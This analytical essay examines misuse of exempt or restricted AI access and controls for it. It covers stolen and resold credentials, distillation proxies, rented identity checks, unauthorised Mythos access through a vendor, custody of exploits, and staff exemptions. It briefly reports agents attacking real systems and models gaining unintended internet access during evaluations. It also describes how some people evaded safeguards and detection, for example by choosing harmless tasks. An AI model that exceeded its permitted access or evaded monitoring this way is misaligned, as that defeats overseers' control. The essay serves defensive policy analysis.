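Ordinary access to AI models is widely stolen and resold. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members collected credentials that Microsoft's customers had publicly exposed, used them to enter accounts on services including Azure OpenAI, and altered those services to bypass safeguards. They then resold access, often at several price levels, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other banned content.

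Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024 from the content being generated with the customers' keys, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It sued ten unnamed people that December and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a proxy with over 3,500 users, but Microsoft published the email as an example of the group's reactions and did not confirm the number.

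The group had to develop tools to defeat the safeguards on the accounts it stole. A thief who wanted to use a model for hacking would need to do much less of that work with a key stolen from a customer exempt from cyber safeguards.

The largest published figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't offer commercially in China. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access from proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned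 an account, a new one replaced it.

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so many may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic identified the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods, sent requests in synchronised patterns or used related network addresses. Other companies had also seen the same actors on their platforms.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to leading models and found that 187 research papers had used them. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (model connections) from three of the services by comparing their answers with the known characteristics of each model, and the answers from 11 did not match. On a set of medical questions, a Google model scored about 84% through the official service and about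 37% through the resellers.

Someone who pays for stolen exempt access may receive a cheaper model with the usual safeguards. This probably makes the market less attractive to attackers, but it doesn't reduce the danger from sellers whose access is genuine.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an independent API. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93% of them dated from 2026. About a fifth of the 1,588 connections the researchers traced could select or rotate accounts, which spreads requests over several free allowances. Bans alone don't stop people, since 58 of the 62 services with available terms explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

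### What a bought identity check means for vetting

Resellers have adapted to identity checks by paying real people to complete them. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed Indonesians who opened Claude accounts for buyers they never met, typically earning one to two US dollars per account. In November 2026 an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks, and a price-tracking site showed offers from 65 yuan, or about US$10. In one rental arrangement, the customer and the person who registered the account could both use it.

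A live selfie check works against someone with a stolen passport, but not when the passport's owner cooperates. Anthropic uses the same kind of check for individuals who apply for Defense Access, so an attacker could pay a stranger a small sum to pass that part of the application. The stranger would still have to invent a believable description of security work.

Business checks have a similar weakness. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that resellers have registered front companies in several regions, including the United States, and used them to get business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from a South Korean newspaper that drew partly on an American one. If the claim is right, some resellers already have the type of account that lets an organisation apply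 for any tier of the cyber program.

None of these sources identifies a stolen, rented or resold account as exempt. The closest is Anthropic's statement that "security research programs", educational accounts and start-up organisations were among the sign-up routes that fraudsters exploited most often. Anthropic tightened verification for all three, but didn't say whether any of the accounts had reduced safeguards.

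This is weak evidence that exempt access doesn't reach unapproved users. Hou and colleagues excluded paid subscriptions and developer APIs, and a member of Anthropic's cyber program must have one or the other. Zhang and colleagues collected their data by December 2025, before OpenAI opened its cyber program. Microsoft's case is older. When Anthropic described its biology exemptions in May 2025, it had hired outside firms to look specifically for markets in exempt organisations' keys, but it did not report any results.

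Exempt accounts will probably also be resold less. A proxy network survives because its operator can replace a banned account within minutes. A new exemption takes days or weeks, and the operator must find another applicant who can pass. The operator would also have to route many customers through a few accounts. If ten exempt accounts had carried the 16 million exchanges, each would have averaged 1.6 million instead of 670. These obstacles only protect against large-scale resale, because a member who sells a few answers to one buyer doesn't need a network.

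### The reported use of Claude Mythos through a contractor

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then giving only to its Glasswing partners. According to Fortune (2026), the users belonged to a private Discord chat and got access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for a contractor.

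Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models, which the group knew from a data breach at another company. The users reportedly avoided cybersecurity questions and gave the model simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

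Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, but this does not confirm that the access took place. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment at that stage. All three outlets relied on Bloomberg for the central claim, so their reports don't corroborate each other. Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the matter.

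The report is still the closest thing to a known case of proxy use of restricted access. The vendor was helping Anthropic develop its models, so even perfect vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have prevented the access. The choice of harmless tasks would also have made it harder to detect. A classifier that looks for dangerous content would find none in a request for a website, and a reviewer who compared the request with the account's purpose might suspect only that an employee was using the account for personal projects. To detect the access, Anthropic would have had to notice that unauthorized people were connecting.

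### Countermeasures and what they cost

Phishing-resistant login uses a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine website, so a fake sign-in page can't capture anything useful. But a member can still sign in and hand the laptop to someone else. The login also doesn't protect API keys, which software uses without anybody signing in, and that is one reason for Anthropic to phase them out of its cyber program.

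A thief may also copy a session after the real user has signed in. Hou and colleagues found that 298 of the 1,588 connections imported or stored login credentials, so the software could continue without a new sign-in. Device binding accepts a session only from the machine where it began. It works well against remote theft and makes casual lending less convenient, but it does not stop a member who lets other people send requests through the approved machine.

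Leak monitoring involves searching public websites and criminal markets for exposed keys. It suits cases like Storm-2139, where the customers had exposed their own credentials, and it intrudes little on privacy because the developer doesn't search customers' conversations. It can't detect a stolen key that the thief uses privately and never posts or sells.

Usage baselines can detect more kinds of sharing. The developer records when and where an account is normally used, how many requests it sends and on what subjects, then investigates large departures. This works well for finding resale, which changes all four, but it can easily miss a thief who sends few requests. Suppose an exempt laboratory sends 20,000 requests a month. Sixty extra requests, in line with the dozens that Anthropic expected an attacker to need, would raise the total by 0.3%, far less than its usual variation between months.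 Only the subject or origin of those requests could reveal the thief, and in a pathogen laboratory the subject might look normal.

A baseline for each person would be more sensitive than one for the whole laboratory, but also more intrusive. It would show the developer which scientist works at night, who has changed projects and what the group is about to publish or patent. Anthropic's proposed answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it is developing for data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. The system combines zero data retention with automated monitoring, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). This would reduce the amount of confidential research that the developer holds. The monitoring would continue, so an employee who objects to having their working habits profiled would gain little.

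Stricter identity checks can also harm people who haven't shared their accounts. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. These were ordinary accounts, but a wrongful suspension in a trusted-access program could interrupt a laboratory's work mid-experiment.

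Some of these controls will be particularly awkward for laboratories. Several scientists often share the computer beside an instrument, and people on different shifts may continue the same analysis under one login. If the developer ties each exemption to a personal laptop, scientists have to leave the instrument to ask the model a question. Visiting students and partners at other institutions are also hard to cover, because they work on the project but aren't part of the approved organisation.

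A better arrangement for shared equipment would be to approve the workstation and have each scientist sign in with their own physical key for a short session. The developer would know which approved person was asking, and the group could keep using one machine. Partners from other institutions would need their own approval, or the laboratory would have to submit their questions to the model and accept responsibility for them.

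## Custody and sharing of hazardous outputs

Signing in with a personal key shows which scientist asked a question, but it doesn't control what happens to the answer. The scientist can email it, print it or leave it on a shared drive, and those copies remain after the developer withdraws the exemption. An exemption controls who may ask, while custody (who may hold an answer and what they may do with it) is mostly left to the user's organisation.

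### Exploits, flaws, laboratory guidance and test material

| Output | Who needs it | How long it stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | The testers, and sometimes the software's maintainer (the person or company responsible for repairing it) | Until users install the repair |
| Undisclosed vulnerability | The maintainer, and defenders who must protect systems in the meantime | Until users install the repair |
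| Sensitive laboratory guidance | Scientists doing the approved work, and their biosafety staff | Indefinitely |
| Test questions and transcripts from safety evaluations | Evaluators, and the staff who build safeguards | Jailbreaks until the developer blocks them; biological or chemical answers indefinitely |

A working exploit seems more dangerous than a description of the same flaw because it saves an attacker work, but capable models are narrowing that difference. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos produced a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. A team that restricts access to its exploits but circulates detailed descriptions of the flaws mainly protects itself against attackers without such a model.

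The questions used to test a model's safeguards can themselves be hazardous, because an attacker could learn from them which steps experts consider important. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives its harmful biology questions only to accepted participants, who must get the model to answer them. The transcript of a successful attempt is more hazardous, since it contains both a working jailbreak and the answer.

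### What the program terms require

OpenAI restricts who can use its model much more closely than how customers handle the model's outputs. OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Romanian application page, includes the English contract for the program that became Daybreak. A customer may give access only to its own personnel with a valid need, and may not sell or share the model's capabilities without written consent. No clause covers where the customer stores an exploit the model produces, which colleagues may read it, or whether the customer must delete it when access ends. OpenAI may have changed the contract since it renamed the program.

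OpenAI's ban on cyber abuse is the closest thing to a publication rule. It allows research and responsible disclosure that don't "provide actionable assistance for abuse". Publishing a working exploit for an unpatched flaw would probably break this rule, but storing one carelessly doesn't clearly break any rule. The customer is responsible for what people do with its approved credentials, but if an employee properly obtains an exploit and someone later steals the file, nobody has misused the credentials.

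The clauses on OpenAI's public form for biology research leave a similar gap. They require insider-risk controls, which a careful institution would extend to saved answers, but OpenAI's examples concern staff and their privileges. It also isn't clear that the 24-hour reporting rule covers the theft of a laboratory protocol that a scientist obtained legitimately months earlier.

In its public guide to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic counts independent coordinated disclosure as internal use, so members don't need a second approval to report a flaw to its maintainer. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a notice sent to one member before the program had tiers, lists the permitted uses and warns of monitoring but gives no instructions for handling exploits. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require members to accept any additional program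 terms before they get access, and those additional terms may contain such instructions.

### Disclosure deadlines

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can repair it, and publishing it only after it is repaired or a deadline passes. The usual deadline is 90 days, although CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45. This is a professional norm rather than a general legal duty, and it applies to all flaws, including those found by a model.

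Anthropic and OpenAI have different disclosure policies for the vulnerabilities they discover themselves. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to publish details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. Neither policy covers vulnerabilities that customers find.

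Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2026 of a coming "patch wave" as AI tools find more flaws, American Banker reported. A 90-day deadline works only if the maintainer can start on a report when it arrives, so Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with each project before sending many reports. If a team has found 200 flaws in a project whose volunteers can handle five a week, the last report will go out after 40 weeks. Pacing helps the volunteers, but the team must protect its list of unreported flaws until then.

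### Export controls

US export controls cover some information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has protected status, such as asylum. Whether the rules apply depends on what the information is, not who wrote it, so they can cover text generated by a model, even a single answer. The government's June 2026 order, by contrast, concerned access to two models.

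The controlled information includes technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins. If a model gives an American laboratory unpublished production details for one of them, a foreign researcher at the laboratory might need a licence to read the answer. Information that is already public is exempt, as are the results of fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. Controlled information that somebody supplies to the scientists for that research is not exempt. It is unclear which of these categories a model's answer would fall into.

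In cybersecurity, the regulations control tools that generate or deliver certain exploits, and the know-how for developing them. They exempt information exchanged to repair a vulnerability or respond to an attack, so a team can explain its exploit to a foreign maintainer. It could need a licence to give the same explanation to a foreign acquaintance who isn't involved in the repair, depending on the country and the recipient.

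### Oversight of pathogen research

US policy on dangerous pathogen research mainly covers experiments. A 2024 policy required federally funded institutions to review work that could, for example, make a listed pathogen more transmissible, and to plan how to limit the risks. In May 2025 an executive order told the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, and suspended federal funding for some of the research in the meantime. The deadline passed without a new policy, so an institution needs to confirm with its funder which rules apply.

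The 2024 policy covers a model's answers only indirectly. It encouraged institutions to oversee purely computational work but didn't require it. A committee reviewing an experiment could ask to see a protocol the model helped to write, but a scientist who obtained the same protocol and never began the experiment would probably escape review. The separate rules on select agents apply to people who possess the pathogens or toxins, or certain genetic material from them, but not to people who possess only written instructions.

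### The developer's copy

Unless a customer has zero data retention, the developer usually keeps its own copy of every answer. Reviewers need these logs to detect misuse, but the logs of exempt customers also contain exploits, unreported flaws and pathogen guidance. An attacker who stole them would get this material without an exemption.

| Arrangement | Where the log is | Who examines an alert | Main custody risk |
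|---|---|---|---|
| Developer retention | The developer's servers, or the cloud provider's on some platforms | The developer's reviewers | One break-in could expose many customers' work |
| Customer-controlled storage | The customer's cloud account | Mainly the customer | Security varies, and a dishonest customer controls the evidence |
| Zero data retention | Normally nowhere after the answer | Nobody can review past conversations | The customer's saved answers remain, with no independent record of them |

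Anthropic keeps conversations with its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer retention (Anthropic, *Covered Models*). It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (Anthropic, *API and data retention*). If flagged conversations arrive at a steady rate, a two-year store holds about 24 times as many as a 30-day store. The two-year store would also be more useful to a thief, because a classifier has already picked out the conversations most likely to be dangerous.

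Business customers can retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, and Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years by default. A red team that writes exploits in Claude Code should therefore check whether its organisation has set a shorter period.

OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer when reasonably necessary to prevent harm, according to its *Your data* page. But courts can override a developer's deletion policy. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that, according to OpenAI, the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because the company had never stored their data.

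Both companies are building systems that leave the log with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces that customers who store their own data under this system can also hold the encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer, whose security team must find people to handle them. This arrangement suits a bank dealing with an employee who misuses the model or a thief who has stolen its key. It is much less effective against a front company, because the people who receive the alerts may be the ones misusing the model. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether it would also receive alerts.

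OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, does alert the developer. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company learns the category and severity of an alert but can't read the conversation. It can then act against the customer, who may choose to share the content in an appeal. To investigate severe risks, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer, then store and read the conversations its classifiers flag. It promises written notice before doing so, which protects honest customers but also gives dishonest ones time to stop.

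Neither company had explained by August how its software would read data that its staff can't see, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, and neither had published an independent audit. For exempt users, customer-controlled storage is a reasonable compromise if the developer still receives an alert it can act on. Without that alert, the developer no longer holds a store of hazardous outputs, but it also loses much of its ability to notice a malicious customer.

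### A red team finds a flaw in a widely used library

Suppose a bank's red team has Red Team Access and tests an open-source library that the bank uses to read uploaded documents. The model finds a flaw that lets a malicious file take over a server, and writes an exploit that works on an isolated test machine. Thousands of other organisations use the library. The team decides to follow the timetable Anthropic uses for its own discoveries.

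Two testers confirm the flaw by hand. They keep the exploit in an encrypted folder that only they and the team leader can open, and don't attach it to the bank's ordinary repair ticket, which hundreds of employees can read. The administrators who protect the bank's servers need to know which versions are affected and how to isolate the servers running them, but they don't need the exploit.

The next day, the team reports the flaw through the maintainer's private security channel, not the public issue tracker. The report includes the affected versions, steps to reproduce the flaw, a suggested repair and a note that a model found it. If the maintainer needs the exploit to test the repair, the team sends it encrypted. If nobody replies within 30 days, the team takes the report to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target for a repair or temporary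 protection drops from 90 days to seven. The maintainer gets seven more days if they are working on it and ask for time.

In this case, the maintainer releases a repair on day 60. The team publishes a short advisory giving the severity, the affected versions and instructions for updating. It holds back the full technical details for another 45 days, until day 105, to give users time to install the repair. Without a repair, it would have published on day 90, or on day 104 if the maintainer had been close to finishing and had asked for the usual extension.

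The 45-day delay is only partial protection. Anyone can compare the library's old and new code to see what the maintainer changed, and a capable model can help turn that change into an exploit. The delay still hinders attackers who can't do this. On day 105, the team can explain the flaw and publish a test for vulnerable versions without releasing the finished exploit. It keeps one copy of the exploit to check that later versions don't bring the flaw back, and deletes the others.

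Anthropic would delete its routine copy of the original conversation after about 30 days, and the flaw it describes would remain unrepaired for that whole time. If monitoring flagged the conversation, as it well might for a working exploit, Anthropic could keep a copy for two years. The team can't delete that copy, so even careful custody at the bank wouldn't cover it.

### How developers and evaluators redact their reports

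Developers also have to decide how much to publish about tests that produced hazardous answers. The public version of Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report leaves out company secrets, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis. It includes one chemical-weapons question as an example and names the kinds of detail graders looked for, but not the correct answers. The average scores show how much the jailbreaks weakened the answers but don't reveal the chemistry.

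Combining these three reasons makes the redactions hard to assess, because a reader can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or a competitor. Anthropic could label each cut with its reason with little effort, and could let an outside reviewer compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

Some evaluators remove the most dangerous questions before testing. The public question sets that Anthropic used in 2025 were redacted this way, which lets other researchers repeat the test, but the scores measure knowledge close to the hazardous material rather than knowledge of the material itself. Evaluators who use secret questions have to consider whether the developer's logs will retain them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable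 5 because data retention would have exposed its private questions. A laboratory with a secret set of pathogen questions would have a stronger reason to refuse.

### Formal custody rules and their costs

The argument for custody rules is that vetting loses much of its value if approved users can pass on what they receive. More than 100 researchers made a related argument in the journal *Science* in February 2026, according to Newsmax. They want governments to limit access to a narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data, much as they already do for health records, and to leave most biological data open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author, said legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Their proposal concerns data that could train future models, but it would be inconsistent to restrict a dataset and let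 an approved user freely circulate equally sensitive guidance from a model.

Anthropic initially required its Project Glasswing partners to keep their discoveries confidential, and critics said this could leave smaller organisations exposed to attack, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported on 18 May that the company was changing the rule, which had lasted about six weeks. Partners can now inform other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, provided they follow responsible-disclosure norms (The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*). A flaw in shared software endangers everyone who runs it, so keeping it secret for longer than a repair takes mostly helps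 attackers who find it independently.

Biology has an older precedent. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave out the methods from papers on bird flu viruses that scientists had adapted to spread between ferrets. Researchers who needed the full text were to receive it separately, but nobody could quickly set up a workable system for deciding who qualified. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared with their methods. The Dutch government also required one of the scientists to obtain an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to the journal.

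Trusted-access programs already keep lists of vetted institutions, which were part of what was missing in 2012. The programs could require each institution to store its most hazardous answers in a named place, record who has copies, report a theft within 24 hours and delete what it no longer needs when access ends. The AI developer couldn't verify the deletion, but the institution would at least know what it held. The rules should let institutions report exploits privately to maintainers immediately, without the AI developer's permission, because any delay leaves users exposed.

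Developers should be more cautious about banning publication by contract. US export rules exempt fundamental research only if the scientists are free to publish it. A laboratory that accepted a ban could lose the exemption for that work, and might then need licences before its foreign staff could read the results.

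## Exemptions for developers' own staff compared with outside users

Developers' employees and contractors also use models with the misuse classifiers off, but the published rules on exemptions deal almost entirely with customers. Anthropic has revealed a lot about its own staff, mainly by reporting a serious failure in August 2026. No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so the comparison below uses Anthropic's staff. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own rules for employees, which may be stricter or looser.

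### What Anthropic has disclosed about staff

In an earlier scaling policy, Anthropic applied its deployment standards to customers and to "internal users (i.e., our employees)". The ASL-3 standard, including its requirement of equivalent assurance for trusted users, therefore formally covered staff. But when Anthropic explained in May 2025 how it controlled exemptions, it described only outside organisations with which it already had a relationship.

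In its longer safeguards report that month, Anthropic allowed exemptions where users' "legitimate business needs require this". Staff could qualify on that ground, but the accompanying checks, such as whether the organisation was legitimate, were again designed for customers. Anthropic's summary of the ways an attacker might get sustained help didn't include an employee who already had access to a model without safeguards.

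Anthropic's rules for model weights are far more specific. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An employee who needs access to them must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then ends automatically. Anthropic described no similar procedure for using a model with its classifiers off, although an employee with such a model can get dangerous answers without stealing the weights.

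Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered threats from "basic" insiders, meaning staff without access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded staff who had that access or could request it. Until May 2025, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses malicious staff, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It recommends that frontier developers make a strong argument that even insiders with the most access can't get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic notes that internal tools may be less restricted than products, and expects a convincing argument to require an internal usage policy and controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive.

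This advice applies only once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. At the lower threshold, where a model can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendation covers customers' use of products and the theft of model weights. It does not cover employees using internal tools, although they could misuse the model as soon as it could help with a weapon.

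Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said it had extended offline monitoring to most internal use of AI agents and was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Both measures followed incidents in which agents attacked real systems, so they mainly address what a model might do by itself. They may also catch a dishonest employee, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether they do.

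### Fifty thousand contractors without classifiers

The failure that Anthropic reported in August involved contractors who chat with its models and rate the answers to produce training data. Anthropic first deployed its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but they didn't run on the platforms these contractors used until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Together, the contractors produced some 133 million exchanges.

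A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the exchanges, and finding them later meant going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors couldn't have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model. It thought such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer.

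Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biology in everything users of the platforms typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other use by contractors | 62 | All |

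The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is fairly good evidence for ordinary contractors, since staff read every flagged transcript. It is weaker evidence for red-teamers, the group a malicious applicant would have had most reason to join. If 30 transcripts chosen at random from 378 are all harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be harmful at the 95% confidence level. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, the largest group. Anthropic may have assumed that its employees had good reasons for their questions.

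The review also gives a first rough idea of how often people misuse access like this. If all 50,000 contractors had access for eleven months and the review would have caught every case of misuse, finding none suggests that fewer than about 1 in 15,000 people a year misuse it. Both assumptions are generous, so the true rate could be higher. The contractors may also not have known that the classifiers were off, in which case a malicious one had no special reason to try.

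On the same platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which ran without classifiers to block biological misuse and was available to them for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported that month, since both involved the same model and a vendor, and the timing matches. If so, Anthropic has now confirmed the access that Bloomberg reported.

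### Staff and customers compared by criterion

The table's last column covers Anthropic's employees and contractors. "Not disclosed" means no rule appears in version 3.4 of the scaling policy, the two May 2025 reports, the post of 31 August or The Next Web's account of the August Risk Report. The 186-page Risk Report itself may disclose more.

| Criterion | Anthropic's Red Team Access | OpenAI's biology addendum | Anthropic's staff exemptions, as disclosed |
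|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and background checks | Business verification; the customer attests to background checks | Verifiable identity and affiliation; background checks "where appropriate" | Employees: not disclosed. Feedback contractors: screening by vendors, often weak |
| Stated purpose | Description of the security work | Authorised biology research described in the application | Not disclosed |
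| Approver | Anthropic | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| Cap on numbers | 75 users | None | Not disclosed; about 50,000 contractors had access by mistake |
| Credential rules | Phishing-resistant sign-in; no API keys in exempt Console workspaces | No specific rule | Not disclosed, except for model weights |
| Monitoring | Data retention and human review of flags by default | The customer names someone to oversee use | Offline monitoring of most internal agent use; none of the contractors' traffic until April 2026 |
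| Expiry | No published end date | An "access period" of unspecified length | Not disclosed, except for model weights |
| Duty to report misuse | None in the public guide | Within 24 hours | Not disclosed; staff may report breaches of the scaling policy anonymously |
| Sanction | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access | Suspension or termination, and liability for some third-party claims | Not disclosed |

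The two customer programs also have gaps, most obviously about when access expires. But customers can find out before applying what Anthropic or OpenAI will ask and what happens after a breach, while the public can't find out the same about Anthropic employees. A company has less reason to publish instructions for its own staff than for applicants, so Anthropic may have good internal rules. Without seeing them, outsiders can't judge whether staff exemptions are as safe as customer exemptions.

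Anthropic promises to investigate reports of scaling policy breaches promptly, protect the people who make them and update its board every quarter. But an employee who notices a colleague asking strange questions about pathogens would first have to recognise this as a possible breach of that policy. OpenAI's biology customers, by contrast, must report any suspected misuse, whichever policy it breaks.

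### The argument for parity

The argument for holding staff to the same standard as outside users has three steps:

1. A hazardous answer is equally hazardous whoever requested it.
2. Employees and contractors can misuse their access or lose control of it.
3. Developers should therefore control staff exemptions as strongly as they control customers' exemptions.

Instructions for growing a pathogen are still dangerous when an Anthropic employee asks for them, and a thief can use a copy taken from an employee or an outside user. However, risk also depends on how likely the person asking is to misuse the answer or let someone else have it.

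A few contractors used a stolen API key, which is direct evidence that contractors misuse access. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he is the clearest example from biology of a trusted employee who did far worse. Someone else can also gain an employee's access without the employee doing anything wrong, for example by stealing a laptop or tricking the employee into approving a sign-in.

The case for parity between staff and outside users also depends on the premise that the developer's ordinary controls over staff don't compensate for the difference. Most objections to parity are based on the claim that they do.

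### Hiring, devices, supervision and testing

A developer knows its employees better than it knows its customers. It interviews them, can check their backgrounds, works beside them and can dismiss them. But neither hiring nor vetting can establish what someone will want to do a year later. Anthropic requires a second person's approval every time someone accesses its model weights, so it evidently didn't consider hiring sufficient protection for them.

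Employees also use company-managed devices, and in 2025 Anthropic was blocking unapproved software on its devices. But Anthropic also asks Red Team Access customers to attest to background checks and organisation-controlled devices, and it adds a cap, data retention and limits on what the access can be used for. If screening and managed devices were enough, customers who had both wouldn't need these additional controls. The remaining advantage with employees is that Anthropic can inspect their laptops, whereas it relies on customers' attestations about theirs. That advantage disappears when a contractor works for a vendor on a device Anthropic doesn't manage.

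Closer supervision should make misuse by staff easier to catch. Anthropic's record in 2026 gives reason to doubt this, since the company missed the unlogged contractor traffic for eleven months. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites another case, in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of old transcripts. An employer can supervise closely only if it keeps records and examines them. Monitoring has improved since then, so the objection based on closer supervision is stronger now than it was in spring.

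The best objection is that evaluators and the people who build classifiers must use unguarded models. This is a good reason to turn classifiers off for those people, but not to turn off logging, skip approval or leave the access open after the test ends. In the contractor case, one setting removed both the classifiers and the logs, although testing only required removing the classifiers.

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices it follows itself. Testers should run the model in an isolated environment, normally without internet access, and keep API keys outside that environment. Every prompt should state the permitted targets, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond them. Identical rules make sense here because the main danger is that an agent escapes, which is equally likely whether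 an Anthropic engineer or an outside tester runs it with the same setup. Whether the user is an employee can affect the risk when the danger is that the user will misuse the model.

### Equal assurance without identical criteria

Parity could mean that staff fill in the same forms as customers and meet the same criteria. It could also mean that their exemptions are equally unlikely to lead to harm, however that is achieved. The example below applies the earlier formula for uncaught cases to invented numbers to show how a developer could meet one standard but not the other.

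| Exempt person | Yearly chance of misuse or loss | Share caught in time | Uncaught cases a year per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customer, logged | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Employee, logged | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Employee, not logged | 1 in 50,000 | None | 0.2 |
| Contractor, not logged | 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 |

If hiring and supervision make an employee five times less likely to cause a case, the developer could stop logging employees and still have fewer cases per person than it does with logged customers. It couldn't do this for a contractor whom a vendor had screened no better than a customer. Equal assurance can therefore allow different rules, depending on how much safer employees are. If they were only twice as safe, an unlogged employee would produce 0.5 cases, the same as a logged customer. A developer that wants lighter rules for its staff should have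 evidence of how much safer they are, and Anthropic has published none.

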